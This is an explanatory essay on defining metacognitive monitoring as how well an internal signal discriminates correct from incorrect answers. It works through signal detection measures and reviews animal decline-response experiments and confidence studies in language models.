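# Can metacognitive monitoring be defined by how well an internal signal separates right from wrong answers?

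## The definition and the terms needed to test it

Metacognition is cognition about cognition. A student uses it when she notices that she doesn't know a chapter well and studies it again. Psychologists commonly divide metacognition into monitoring and control, a division Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out in 1990. Monitoring is getting information about how one's own thinking is going, and control is acting on that information. In a typical experiment on monitoring in people, the subject answers questions and states how confident she is in each answer, and the experimenter checks whether her confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

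Researchers have also looked for metacognitive monitoring in animals and in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Animals cannot say how sure they are, and what LLMs say about their confidence may have little to do with what goes on inside them, so researchers must decide what to count as monitoring in both cases.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli (2026) writes that "metacognitive monitoring is the discriminability of an internal signal for correctness". Discriminability here means how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. He adds that monitoring requires no "distinct second-order system". On this functional definition, a system monitors itself if some quantity inside it tends to be higher when it is right, whatever produces the quantity and whatever the system does with it. Cacioli uses the average log-probability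 that four small language models gave to the words of their answers. He describes this quantity as a measure of fluency and denies that a high score shows a model "knows that it knows" in any deep sense.

He also presents the definition as a parallel to the measures used in animal research, citing *Animal metacognition* (Smith, Couchman and Beran, 2014). The precedent is partial. Comparative psychologists do score animals by whether they behave differently when they are likely to be wrong, but the 2014 paper is mainly about whether learned associations between stimuli, responses and rewards can explain what a dolphin, pigeons, rats, monkeys and apes did in such experiments. Smith and colleagues conclude that associative models miss important phenomena. They also describe the human capacity that interests them as monitoring one's "states of uncertainty and knowing", whereas a signal can separate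 right answers from wrong ones without being about anybody's state of knowing.

### Type 1 and type 2 tasks

The terms for measuring this separation come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. For example, someone on a foggy street may have to decide whether a person is approaching. Sounds and outlines combine into a single strength of evidence, x, which varies between occasions but tends to be larger when somebody is there. The observer answers yes whenever x exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Making a judgement about the world, as the observer does here, is called a type 1 task.

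Two numbers describe how she does. Her sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence when somebody is there and the average when nobody is, in units of the standard deviation of the noise. The criterion, c, expresses her leaning towards yes or no. An experimenter can recover both from the hit rate (the share of trials with a signal on which she says yes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of empty trials on which she says yes). Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formulas:

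d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an observer who says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without one. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35. Their z values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d' is 1.17. The second formula gives a c of −0.20, a slight bias towards yes. A more cautious observer with equally good eyesight would have fewer hits and fewer false alarms but the same d'.

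After answering yes or no, the observer in a type 2 task judges whether her answer was correct, usually by rating her confidence. High confidence in a correct response is a type 2 hit, and high confidence in an error is a type 2 false alarm. Type 2 sensitivity is how well the ratings separate correct responses from errors.

Most confidence scales have more than two grades, so any single line between "high" and "low" is arbitrary. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes drawing the line at every grade in turn. Each position gives one type 2 hit rate and one type 2 false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates traces the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under this curve is called AUROC2. An area of 0.5 is chance and an area of 1 is perfect separation.

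Landy proves that, for type 1 tasks, the area under the curve equals the probability of ranking a random signal trial above a random empty one. By the same reasoning, AUROC2 is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. Suppose a system gives four correct answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong ones with confidence 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Pairing each correct answer with each error gives twelve pairs. The correct answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each outrank all three errors, so nine pairs are in the right order. The correct answer at 0.4 outranks only the error at 0.3, which adds one more. AUROC2 is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83.

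### Calibration and discrimination

Halving all seven confidence values in that example leaves AUROC2 at 0.83, because their order does not change. But it makes calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of success, much worse. The original values average 0.60, close to the system's accuracy of four in seven, or 0.57, while the halved values average 0.30.

Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show that a model can do well on calibration or discrimination without doing well on the other. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC2 is 0.5. Model B reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, with an accuracy of 80%. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, yet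 its AUROC2 is 1. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme example, in which a participant reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every error. This participant discriminates perfectly but is enormously overconfident.

The functional definition depends only on discrimination, so the participant who is 99% sure of every mistake counts as a flawless monitor. This is reasonable enough for software that ranks answers and discards the lowest, but a person who believes the 99% will be badly misled whenever the answer is wrong.

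### What a good score depends on

This arithmetic does not require a second process. In Maniscalco and Lau's model, one internal response x yields both the answer and the confidence. Which side of the criterion x falls on determines the answer, and its distance from the criterion determines the confidence. For example, an observer might have a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion, and report high confidence whenever x is more than one unit from that criterion. She would then give high confidence to 59% of her correct answers and only 14% of her errors, without any process that examines the decision.

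Explanations of this form are first-order accounts, in which confidence comes from the same signal about the world that drives the decision. They are the best technical support for the functional definition because they show that ordinary decision-making can produce good type 2 performance. They also raise doubts about the definition, since ordinary decision-making plus a measurement of its signal may not deserve a separate name.

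In such a model, type 2 sensitivity also rises and falls with type 1 sensitivity. Fleming and Lau give the limiting case of an observer who performs at chance. She is right only by luck, and nothing in her evidence could distinguish the lucky guesses from the others. An easier task will raise AUROC2 even if the observer has become no better at judging herself. Meta-d' addresses this problem by estimating the type 1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because meta-d' has the same units as d', a researcher can divide meta-d' by d' to measure metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost in forming the rating. As Servajean and Servajean note, the ratio can also exceed 1 if further information arrives between the decision and the rating. A ratio above 1 would suggest that the confidence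 rating was based partly on something besides the original signal.

In their own experiment, they gave three language models released in 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) three two-choice tasks, with a confidence rating on a five-point scale after each answer. Every model's ratio was above 0.5 but below 1 on every task. On the task of detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's d' was more than double that of either other model, but its lead in efficiency was too small to show whether it mattered in practice. Without the correction, much of what could look like superior self-monitoring on such a task may simply be skill at the task.

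Meta-d' requires a two-way choice, so Cacioli does not use it for open-ended questions, and it has weaknesses even where it applies. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures on large sets of human data. To test their validity, he lowered confidence by one point on a few correct trials and raised it by one point on a few errors. All 17 scores fell, as they should. But AUROC2 and uncorrected meta-d' both rose steeply as the task became easier. The ratio of meta-d' to d' stayed nearly level, but its values agreed poorly between one day's testing and another's. The validity check establishes that a measure tracks the link between confidence and accuracy, but a measure could pass it whatever mechanism produced that link.

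Variation in difficulty between items causes a further problem. Fleming and Lau assume that the experimenter holds difficulty roughly constant, so that fluctuations in accuracy and confidence can be attributed to noise inside the observer. When hard and easy items are mixed, a signal that only tracks item difficulty will also separate right answers from wrong ones, and another person might separate them equally well just by reading the questions. Cacioli's wording allows such a signal as long as it is internal.

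### Four things "monitoring" may require

Much of the disagreement about animals and machines arises because people use the same word for at least four different requirements. The list below is meant to help sort claims and is not an established taxonomy.

1. Discrimination: a signal inside the system separates its correct responses from its errors.
2. Use: the system itself draws on that signal, for example to skip a trial, look for more information or report its confidence.
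3. Separate evaluation: the signal comes from a computation that assesses the decision using information at least partly independent of what produced it.
4. Self-representation: the system represents its own state as such, as its own uncertainty or ignorance. This takes a metarepresentation, that is, a representation whose content concerns another mental state or representation.

A kitchen scale can show how these terms differ. Suppose a failing battery makes the scale misread. The battery's voltage then separates good readings from bad ones, perhaps very well, so the scale achieves discrimination even though no part of it checks the voltage. If we add a circuit that blanks the display when the voltage drops, the scale also uses the signal. The circuit even works from information independent of the weight on the pan, which is much of what separate evaluation requires, but few people would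 say the scale has a view of itself.

Whether monitoring requires a system to use its signal depends on how one reads Nelson and Narens. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, is designed around their distinction between monitoring and control, under which acting on a signal is control. A system could then monitor without acting on its signal. This possibility makes little practical difference in animal studies, because an animal's actions are the experimenter's main evidence. With a language model, researchers can use the model's own report as the signal or measure a signal directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the model's report. The model answers a question and gives a yes or no judgement about its own knowledge, and a "yes" that accompanies a correct answer counts as a hit. Cacioli takes the signal from the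 model's output probabilities, and the model need not use it.

The demand for separate evaluation has a theoretical basis. According to *Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of why unskilled people overrate themselves, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw hold that a second-order model best explains metacognition. In such a model, the process that produces confidence is coupled with the one that performs the task but distinct from it. Neuropsychology gives this model some support. In *Metacognition*, Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) point to brain damage that impairs people's judgement of their own performance but leaves the performance intact, which is hard to explain if a single signal produces both the performance and the judgement. They also describe models in which a single signal does produce both, and they treat the choice between the two kinds of model as an empirical question whose answer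 may differ between tasks.

The same three authors explain why neither use nor separate evaluation amounts to self-representation. They distinguish the order of a behaviour from the level of a representation. A confidence rating is second-order behaviour because it depends on another response, but the subject may produce it using information about the stimulus, without representing her decision. Evidence that a separate brain process governs the rating also does not show that this process represents the decision as a decision.

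The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes nearly the same distinction in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, a reply to the paper that Cacioli cites. In one sense, a process is metacognitive if it monitors and controls other cognitive processes without metarepresenting them, as directing attention does. In the other sense, it must involve metarepresentation of oneself. Carruthers thinks the primate experiments give strong evidence for the first and little for the second. He says self-representation could come from the human mindreading system "or whatever other system is responsible", so mindreading is only one possible basis. Mindreading, also called theory of mind, is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs and knowledge to others or to oneself.

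Some work on language models uses "metacognitive monitoring" in a sense closer to self-representation. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can report which of their internal belief states is dominant. The experimenters change the model's internal state but keep the input text the same. If the report changes, it cannot have come from the text alone. This is a much stricter requirement than a high AUROC2, but a model's report might depend causally on an internal state without representing that state as the model's own.

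Self-representation does not guarantee discrimination either. Someone may often think about how sure she is, and report it sincerely, while her confidence is unrelated to whether she is right, giving an AUROC2 of 0.5. The four demands therefore cannot be ranked so that meeting one means meeting all those below it.

### Why discrimination might be enough

The first argument for treating discrimination as sufficient for metacognitive monitoring is that measuring it doesn't require language. A researcher needs only a set of responses marked right or wrong and a graded signal for each. The signal can be a spoken rating, the time an animal will wait for a reward, the firing of a neuron, or a probability inside a language model. Fleming and colleagues warn that relying on subjective report rules out animals and infants from the start and risks equating metacognition with consciousness before anyone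 has shown that the two go together.

Another argument for the functional definition is that animals should not have to meet a higher standard than humans, a view Fleming and colleagues attribute to Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen. Researchers routinely credit people with metacognition based on confidence ratings, without first proving that a metarepresentation produced them. If the functional definition is too lenient for a rat or a language model, it may also be too lenient for much of the research on humans.

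A common measure also allows comparisons that would otherwise be impossible. Fleming and Lau wrote in 2014 that several studies had established metacognitive sensitivity in some nonhuman animals, but that nobody knew whether macaques matched people in metacognitive efficiency. Researchers can pursue a numerical answer to that question without first agreeing on what a macaque mentally represents. Similarly, a user deciding which of a model's answers to discard can use a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, however that separation arises.

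The drawback is that researchers can agree on the measurements and still disagree about what is being measured. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of experiments on apes and monkeys, reports a consensus that at least some species have mechanisms for monitoring and controlling their cognitive processes, but a continuing debate over whether those mechanisms count as metacognition. Carruthers would settle the matter by dropping the word "metacognition", and he urges Smith and colleagues to speak instead of executive processes and metarepresentational processes and to study each in its own right.

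## A dolphin and monkeys that decline hard perceptual trials

Animals can't give verbal reports, so comparative psychologists add a decline response to an ordinary type 1 task. This lets the animal skip a trial, usually for a small sure reward or an easier trial. If the animal mostly skips trials it would have got wrong, its behaviour separates its correct responses from its errors, and something inside it must carry that information. Researchers have since offered language models a similar choice.

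The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues first tried this in 1995 with a bottlenose dolphin named Natua. In the design Smith and colleagues (2019) describe, half the tones were High tones of exactly 2,100 Hz and half were Low tones from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A tone of 1,200 Hz is easy to tell from the High tone, but one of 2,099 Hz differs from it by less than 0.05 per cent. Natua swam to one lever for High and another for Low, and earned a fish when he was right. A third lever brought up an easier trial on which he could earn his fish. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming reports in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* that Natua learned to press the third lever only on the more difficult trials.

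Natua also wavered between the High and Low levers, and the longer he wavered, the more likely he was to choose the third. Nobody had trained or rewarded the wavering, so it looks more like a sign of his state than the lever press does. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, looked for similar behavior in three chimpanzees. The animals had to choose between pictures on a touch screen by working out the pictures' rank from pairs they had already learned. All three wavered more often when the choice was harder, but they were right on nearly every trial, so there were few errors that the wavering could have signaled.

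An animal could also use its own hesitation as a cue. It can feel its body swaying, and it could learn to press the third lever after swaying for a while, much as it might learn to press it after a buzzer. At least some monkeys do not seem to rely on such cues. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys in one experiment did not use their reaction times to judge their confidence unless the researchers disrupted activity in part of the prefrontal cortex.

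A corresponding task for monkeys came two years after the dolphin experiment and is described by Smith (2003) in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*. A monkey looked at a box of lit pixels on a screen and moved a cursor with a joystick. Moving it to the box meant "dense", which was correct if the box held exactly 2,950 pixels. Moving it to a letter S meant "sparse", which was correct if the box held any fewer. After an error, the monkey got no reward and had to wait for the next trial. Moving the cursor to a star skipped the trial and led to a new one that the monkey was sure to win. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that many boxes were near the limit of what the monkeys could tell apart.

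Two monkeys, Abel and Baker, and seven people did the task. All of them used the star most where their "sparse" and "dense" responses were equally common, meaning they were performing at chance. When Smith aligned the participants' curves so that this point fell at about 2,700 pixels for each, the human and monkey graphs looked almost alike. The people said they chose the star when they could not tell the answer.

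### The two-criterion model

Signal detection theory needs only one addition to describe these results. The observer has two criteria, a and b, instead of one. She responds "sparse" when the evidence x falls below a, responds "dense" when it falls above b, and declines when it falls between them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a stimulus produces evidence m on average, the share of trials she declines is

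P(decline) = Φ(b − m) − Φ(a − m)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of the standard normal curve that lies below z. Suppose the category boundary is at 0 and the criteria are at −0.5 and 0.5. For a stimulus exactly on the boundary, the formula gives 0.69 − 0.31, so she declines 38% of the time. One unit away from the boundary it gives 0.31 − 0.07, or 24%. Two units away it gives 6%. The result is a hump centred on the hardest stimuli, like the curve for the star.

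The same numbers give the observer's accuracy, both on the trials she accepts and on trials where she has no option to decline and must use a single criterion at 0:

| Distance from boundary | Trials declined | Accuracy with no option to decline | Accuracy on trials accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 24% | 84% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 98% | 99% |

Many researchers have treated the gap between the last two columns as a mark of metacognition, reasoning that an animal does better on trials it has chosen because it knows which ones it can get right. In the model, though, the gap comes from x alone. When the stimulus is one unit from the boundary, the observer would have been right on 62% of the trials she declined, against 91% of those she accepted. The stimulus is equally difficult on all of these trials, but noise pushes her impression towards the boundary on some and away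 from it on others. She can sort the trials using only her impression of density, which someone who knew only the pixel count could not do.

We can describe the band between the criteria as the range where the animal is unsure, with the star meaning "I can't tell". We can also say that the animal has learned three categories (sparse, medium and dense) and uses the star for medium. The equation, the values of a and b and the predicted percentages are the same under both descriptions. Smith accepts that the model is "moot on this fundamental point" and would fit automatic behaviour as well as conscious deliberation. This also weakens any argument from the similarity of the human and monkey graphs, since two different processes could produce the same graph.

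Smith nevertheless rejects the three-category description. Near the threshold, a true dense box and an almost dense one often make the same impression, so the animal cannot reliably tell from the impression which response will earn a reward. He compares this with traffic lights. Drivers know what to do at red or green, but if the light changed gradually from one to the other, each driver would have to decide whether it was green enough. Smith concludes that ambiguous impressions call for a slower, controlled kind of decision. His argument works well for the sparse and dense responses, whose outcomes are unpredictable near the threshold, but less well for the star, which has the same outcome every time. An animal could learn that choosing the star after an ambiguous impression leads to a sure win as easily as it learns anything else.

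### Rats and the reward for declining

Rewards became central to the dispute when Foote and Crystal (2007) concluded in *Metacognition in the Rat* that rats know when they do not know the answer. In their experiment, a rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long, divided at about 4 seconds. The rat could sometimes decline the test before taking it. According to Crystal (2019), a correct answer earned six pellets, declining earned three and an error earned none. The rats declined more often as the durations became harder to classify. Their accuracy also fell with difficulty, and it fell further when they had to take the test than when they had chosen to.

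The two-criterion model produces both results. In the table, accuracy is 14 percentage points lower at one unit from the boundary than at two when there is no option to decline, but only 8 points lower on accepted trials.

The rewards also gave a rat that was only maximising its pellets no need to decline. Declining earned a sure three pellets and a right answer earned six, so declining paid better only when the chance of being right was below 50%, and a rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time. Most of the rats may have behaved accordingly. *Metacognition in the rat*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that five of the eight rats never declined a test, easy or hard. The other three declined 0%, 40% and 20% of easy tests and 15%, 70% and 45% of hard ones. If this count is right, the rise in declining rests on three animals, which may have preferred a sure three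 pellets to a gamble on six.

The behavioural psychologists John Staddon, Jeremie Jozefowiez and Daniel Cerutti replied to the rat study in the year it appeared, and later set out their case more fully in *Metacognition in animals* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009). Their "behavioral economic model" uses familiar principles of learning and has no component that monitors anything. In most of the tasks animals had done, the model meets the usual criteria for metacognition, including higher accuracy on chosen than on forced trials. The three psychologists call metacognition "a necessarily ill-defined concept" and recommend building better models of the behaviour instead of refining the tests for it.

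Smith's group had reached a similar verdict on many of the experiments in 2008, including some of its own. The group first simulated an observer that used two criteria in the rats' task. Durations ran from step 1 to step 71, with the dividing line at step 36 and the criteria at steps 23 and 49. The group then tried to reproduce the observer's behaviour with a purely associative simulation. The tendency to answer "short" is strongest for the shortest noise and fades exponentially as noises get longer. The tendency to answer "long" is strongest for the longest noise and fades in the same way as noises get shorter. Declining always earns the same food, so the tendency to decline is constant. The simulated animal makes whichever response is strongest.

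A little algebra shows why this works. At a distance of d steps from the nearer end of the scale, the strength of the better answer is e^(−0.098d) with the best-fitting value, and the attraction of declining is 0.110. The animal therefore declines when

e^(−0.098d) < 0.110, that is, when d > 22.5

Counting 22.5 steps inwards from steps 1 and 71 gives a band from 23.5 to 48.5, which is almost exactly the band between the original criteria. The two simulations' predictions differed by 0.4 percentage points on average. The associative simulation also did better on chosen than on forced trials, although it did not represent its chance of answering correctly.

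Removing the food reward for declining does not solve the problem by itself. In another simulation, of the monkeys' density task, declining had a slight constant attraction, and the tendency to answer "sparse" or "dense" was weaker for impressions that had led to more errors in the past. With the best-fitting values, the simulated animal declined whenever answering had led to an error more than about 23% of the time, which reproduced the target pattern to within 0.2 percentage points. An animal that gets feedback after every trial has the information it needs to learn this rule. In *Play it Again*, Foote and Crystal (2011) accept that explanations such as stimulus generalisation, the spread of a learned response to similar stimuli, may account for apparent metacognition in animals, and they developed a new test for that reason.

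Real animals do respond to the rewards for declining. In a separate study in which declining earned nothing, rats did not decline trials with sounds near their threshold. Rats may have the ability but need a reward to use it, so this result does not prove that they lack it. But it makes Foote and Crystal's positive result hard to interpret as evidence of anything more than a response to the food reward.

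A good fit cannot establish the associative account either. In 2016 Smith and two other researchers fitted both models to about 3,000 trials by a macaque that earned nothing for declining. The associative model missed the observed percentages by 1.9 points on average and the two-criterion model by 1.4. When they fitted one model to the other's predictions, the average gap was 0.13 points. With two adjustable numbers each, the models produce practically the same curve. The associative account differs in claiming that the animal learned those numbers from rewards and penalties, and an experimenter can interfere with that learning.

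### Delaying and reordering the feedback

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) separated uncertainty responses from reinforcement by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials. A monkey judged a series of boxes as sparse or dense, or declined them. It then received all of its rewards and time-outs for the block together, in scrambled order, so a time-out could no longer teach it to avoid the box that had caused it. The researchers next moved the monkey to new discriminations, on which it had never had trial-by-trial feedback.

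One monkey kept declining in a sensible way. Its rate of declining rose to a peak and then fell, but the peak was not at the true boundary, which was level 21 of 41. The monkey declined level 12 and level 20 equally often, although it was right on 92% of the level 12 trials it attempted and on only 22% of the level 20 trials. An animal that had learned which boxes brought time-outs would have avoided level 20 far more than level 12. The associative model therefore fitted badly, missing by 5 percentage points on average and by 7 for the declines over most of the range.

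This is good evidence against learning from errors, but it is a hard case for the functional definition. The monkey behaved as if the boundary lay at about level 16, halfway between the two levels. Level 20 looked fairly dense to it, and it usually answered "dense", which was wrong. Its declines depended on how ambiguous a box seemed by its own standard, and they separated its correct responses from its errors poorly on the very levels that make the result convincing. An animal that had learned the pattern of time-outs would have shown higher type 2 sensitivity. If the monkey was monitoring its uncertainty, it was doing so with a mistaken idea of the task, and its monitoring would count as poor under a definition based on correctness.

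The result also came from a single animal. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues repeated the approach with people and monkeys, transferring them to new tasks and delaying and rearranging their feedback. Both species still declined the hardest trials. The researchers present this as possible evidence of a higher-level decision process, which need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness.

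Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, answered with a model of simple reinforcement learning that keeps a strength for each pairing of an impression with a response and updates the strengths as rewards arrive. Delayed feedback does not necessarily rule out such a model, because the animal may not need feedback on the hard trials. In the simulation of the rats' task, the strength of an answer fades with distance from the easy stimuli at the ends of the scale, so answers to the middle stimuli are weak even if the animal has never made an error on them. An animal rewarded on easy stimuli could therefore decline the hard ones the first time it saw them.

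This kind of spreading most naturally puts the hump in the middle of the stimuli the animal was trained on, so the off-centre hump from 2006 is harder to explain. Smith's group conceded in 2008 that an associative model could shift the curve if it assumed that the monkey remembered rewards for dense boxes better than rewards for sparse ones. But someone would then have to explain why the monkey's memory was lopsided, particularly when its strategy was losing it rewards. Each added assumption makes the associative account less simple, and simplicity was the main reason for preferring it.

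Transfer to different kinds of stimuli is even harder to explain by spreading, because a new task may have no easy, familiar examples to spread from. In a 2006 experiment, monkeys had six trials with each pair of new shapes to learn which one earned a reward, and they could ask for hints. They asked more often on the first trial, when they could not have known the answer, than on the other five, although nobody had trained them to use the option this way. A monkey could produce the same pattern by asking for a hint whenever the shapes looked unfamiliar, without assessing what it knew.

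In another experiment from the same year, monkeys judged whether an array held more or fewer dots than a central number that changed daily. They declined the arrays closest to that number even though declining only ended the trial. They could not have relied on a fixed category of "medium" arrays, but they did get feedback during the task and could have learned each day's middle from it. Jozefowiez and colleagues discuss this study and the delayed-feedback study in a comment on Smith's demand for "pure", unrewarded decline responses. Even a pure response has some value, since it spares the animal a likely time-out and brings the next chance of food sooner.

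### Is declining different from choosing a middle category?

Experiments with capuchin monkeys test whether declining a trial is just a way of classifying a stimulus as intermediate. Smith's group gave six capuchins the same density stimuli in two tasks. In one, they could decline the intermediate boxes. In the other, they could classify these boxes as "middle". The capuchins used the middle response readily but hardly ever declined, which suggests that declining takes more than a middle category. But correct middle responses earned food and declining did not, so the rewards alone might explain the difference.

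Experiments that give macaques a second, simultaneous task are more persuasive. When a macaque has to hold something else in mind, its use of the decline response suffers far more than its sparse and dense responses do. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports the same pattern more widely, with competing mental load and disruption of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex both impairing monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy on the perceptual task. If all three responses were simply habits attached to different densities, it is hard to see why one should depend so much more on attention or working memory. Defenders of an associative account could add that the decline response takes more effort, but they would then be accepting that it works differently from the other two. Carruthers instead proposes that the animal's degrees of belief about the world guide its choice without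 any thoughts about its own mind. A greater demand on attention is not obviously a problem for that explanation.

All of these tasks infer an animal's monitoring from how the animal acts on it. Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, point out that a person may be quite sure of an answer but withhold it because errors are heavily penalized, or doubt it but give it anyway because withholding earns nothing. In their experiments with people, they collect a confidence rating separately from the decision to answer, so they can tell poor monitoring from a cautious policy. A decline response reflects both monitoring and policy. In the model, moving the criteria from ±0.5 to ±1 raises declines at the boundary from 38% to 68% without changing the quality of the evidence. A rat that never declines might therefore have excellent information about its errors but no reason to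 use it.

Goldsmith and Koriat suggest that hesitation could provide the missing measure of confidence. An experimenter could change the rewards and check whether the animal declined more often while its hesitation stayed the same. Researchers have since found another graded measure, how much time an animal will wager on its answer. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* reports that four monkeys had a ratio of meta-d' to d' above zero in both a perceptual and a memory task. This establishes that the monkeys' wagers discriminated between right and wrong answers, but not that the monkeys evaluated those answers separately, since a first-order account also predicts a ratio above zero.

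The associative account remains a serious explanation wherever an animal gets feedback after each trial, especially if it also gains something by declining. This includes Natua, Foote and Crystal's rats and the original density task. The account has become much less attractive for macaques, because a single explanation based on uncertainty covers the results with delayed feedback, the transfer to new tasks and the effects of mental load, while associative theorists need a different addition for each. The macaque experiments are evidence that the monkeys respond flexibly to ambiguous evidence and use attention to do so, but they give little reason to think that the monkeys also represent their own ignorance. The stimulus was present in all of the density and pitch tasks, so the animal could have been judging the stimulus instead of itself. Robert Hampton's memory task addresses this by making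 the monkey choose after the picture has gone.

Under the functional definition, the macaques would qualify as monitoring on either account. In the two-criterion model, the distance of x from the boundary separates correct responses from errors. In the associative model, the strength of the best response separates them equally well, because it is the same quantity as that distance on a different scale.

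## Monkeys that decline memory tests

In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton published *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, an experiment on metamemory, the monitoring and control of one's own memory. *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* (Shea and Heyes, 2009) describes the third part of Hampton's experiment. A monkey saw one of four pictures on a touch screen, with a new set of four each day. The screen then went blank for between 12.5 and 200 seconds, after which two flags usually appeared. Touching one started a memory test, in which all four pictures appeared and the monkey earned a peanut if it picked the one it had seen. Touching the other skipped the test and earned a pellet of ordinary monkey food, which the monkey liked less. On about a third of the trials only the test flag appeared, so the monkey had to take the test.

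The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on forced ones. As the delay grew, one monkey's accuracy fell on forced tests but stayed high on chosen tests, and it declined tests more often. Hampton also ran trials with no picture to remember, and the monkeys declined the great majority of those tests. The evidence came from only two monkeys, though, and Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022), in *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, credit only one of them with both doing better on chosen tests and declining more as its memory weakened.

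The fact that a monkey declines more tests after long delays proves little by itself, since it could have learned that tests after a long wait tend to go badly. Shea and Heyes explain why the forced tests matter. Suppose that after 100 seconds the monkey still remembers the picture on half of the trials and then picks correctly 90% of the time. On the other half it has forgotten, and guessing among four pictures gives it 25%. Its accuracy on forced tests is then 57.5%. If it declines 100-second tests based only on the delay, it also scores 57.5% on the ones it takes. If it declines when it has forgotten, it scores 90% on the ones it takes. Hampton's monkey was closer to the second case, so it cannot have relied on the delay alone.

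The monkey might still have relied on the picture. Yamato and colleagues cite an objection by the psychologist Josep Call that an animal could decline whenever a picture looks complicated or hard to remember. This rule would produce a gap between chosen and forced tests at every delay, but it would not explain why the monkey declined more as the delay grew, or why it declined when there had been no picture. A critic could add that the monkey also used the elapsed time and took the safe pellet whenever a trial seemed odd, but that account needs three rules to explain what the single rule "decline when the memory is weak" would explain.

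### Four ways to produce a decline

Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, a 2009 review, sorts the possible causes of such behaviour into four classes.

In the first, the animal learns to associate declining with a cue in its environment. Tones near 2,100 Hz were hard for the dolphin Natua, so he could have learned to press the third lever when he heard them. Hampton suggests testing this by moving the whole task up to 3,100 Hz, where a dolphin that had only learned about particular tones would have to learn again when to decline. Even a stray noise or an itch could be a cue, because it disrupts performance and the animal can notice it.

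The second class consists of cues from the animal's own behaviour, such as wavering or answering slowly. In one series of experiments, monkeys bet tokens on each answer before finding out whether it was right. They bet more after correct answers, and still did so when the task changed from perception to memory. However, slow answers were more often wrong and more often followed by small bets. A monkey could have based its bets on how quickly it answered, a rule that would work equally well in the new task.

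Hampton calls the third class response competition, and it does not require the animal to notice anything about its own memory. An animal that knows the answer gives it at once, which leaves no time for other behaviour. An animal with no strong inclination towards any answer is more likely to do something else, including pressing the decline key. This could explain how apes and monkeys behave in the tubes task. Someone hides food in one of several opaque tubes, and the animal can bend down to look inside before choosing. Animals look more often when they did not see the food go in. They may do so because they know that they don't know where it is, or because no tube attracts them strongly enough to stop them looking around.

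The last is introspection, in which the animal responds to a private state such as the weakness of its memory. Hampton describes three versions. The animal might detect that a memory is present without knowing its content, call up the picture and judge how vivid it is, or recall the occasion on which it saw the picture. He thinks researchers can infer introspection in animals only by ruling out the alternatives, and he assesses how far each study does so:

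| Study | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys judging pixel density (1997) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys remembering lists of shapes (1998) | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes (2001, 2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys betting on their answers | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
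| Rats judging the length of a noise (2007) | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Hampton's memory test (2001) | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Introspection is a possible explanation in every row. Hampton's own study fares best, mainly because the monkey chose whether to take the test before it saw the test pictures, so it could not base that choice on comparing them, wavering between them or being drawn to the right one. In the list experiment, by contrast, the decline option appeared with the shape the monkey had to judge. One monkey, Baker, often declined when the shape had not been on the list, although he was usually right about such shapes. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on those trials. If so, he may have been responding to his own slowness even where it was a poor guide to his accuracy.

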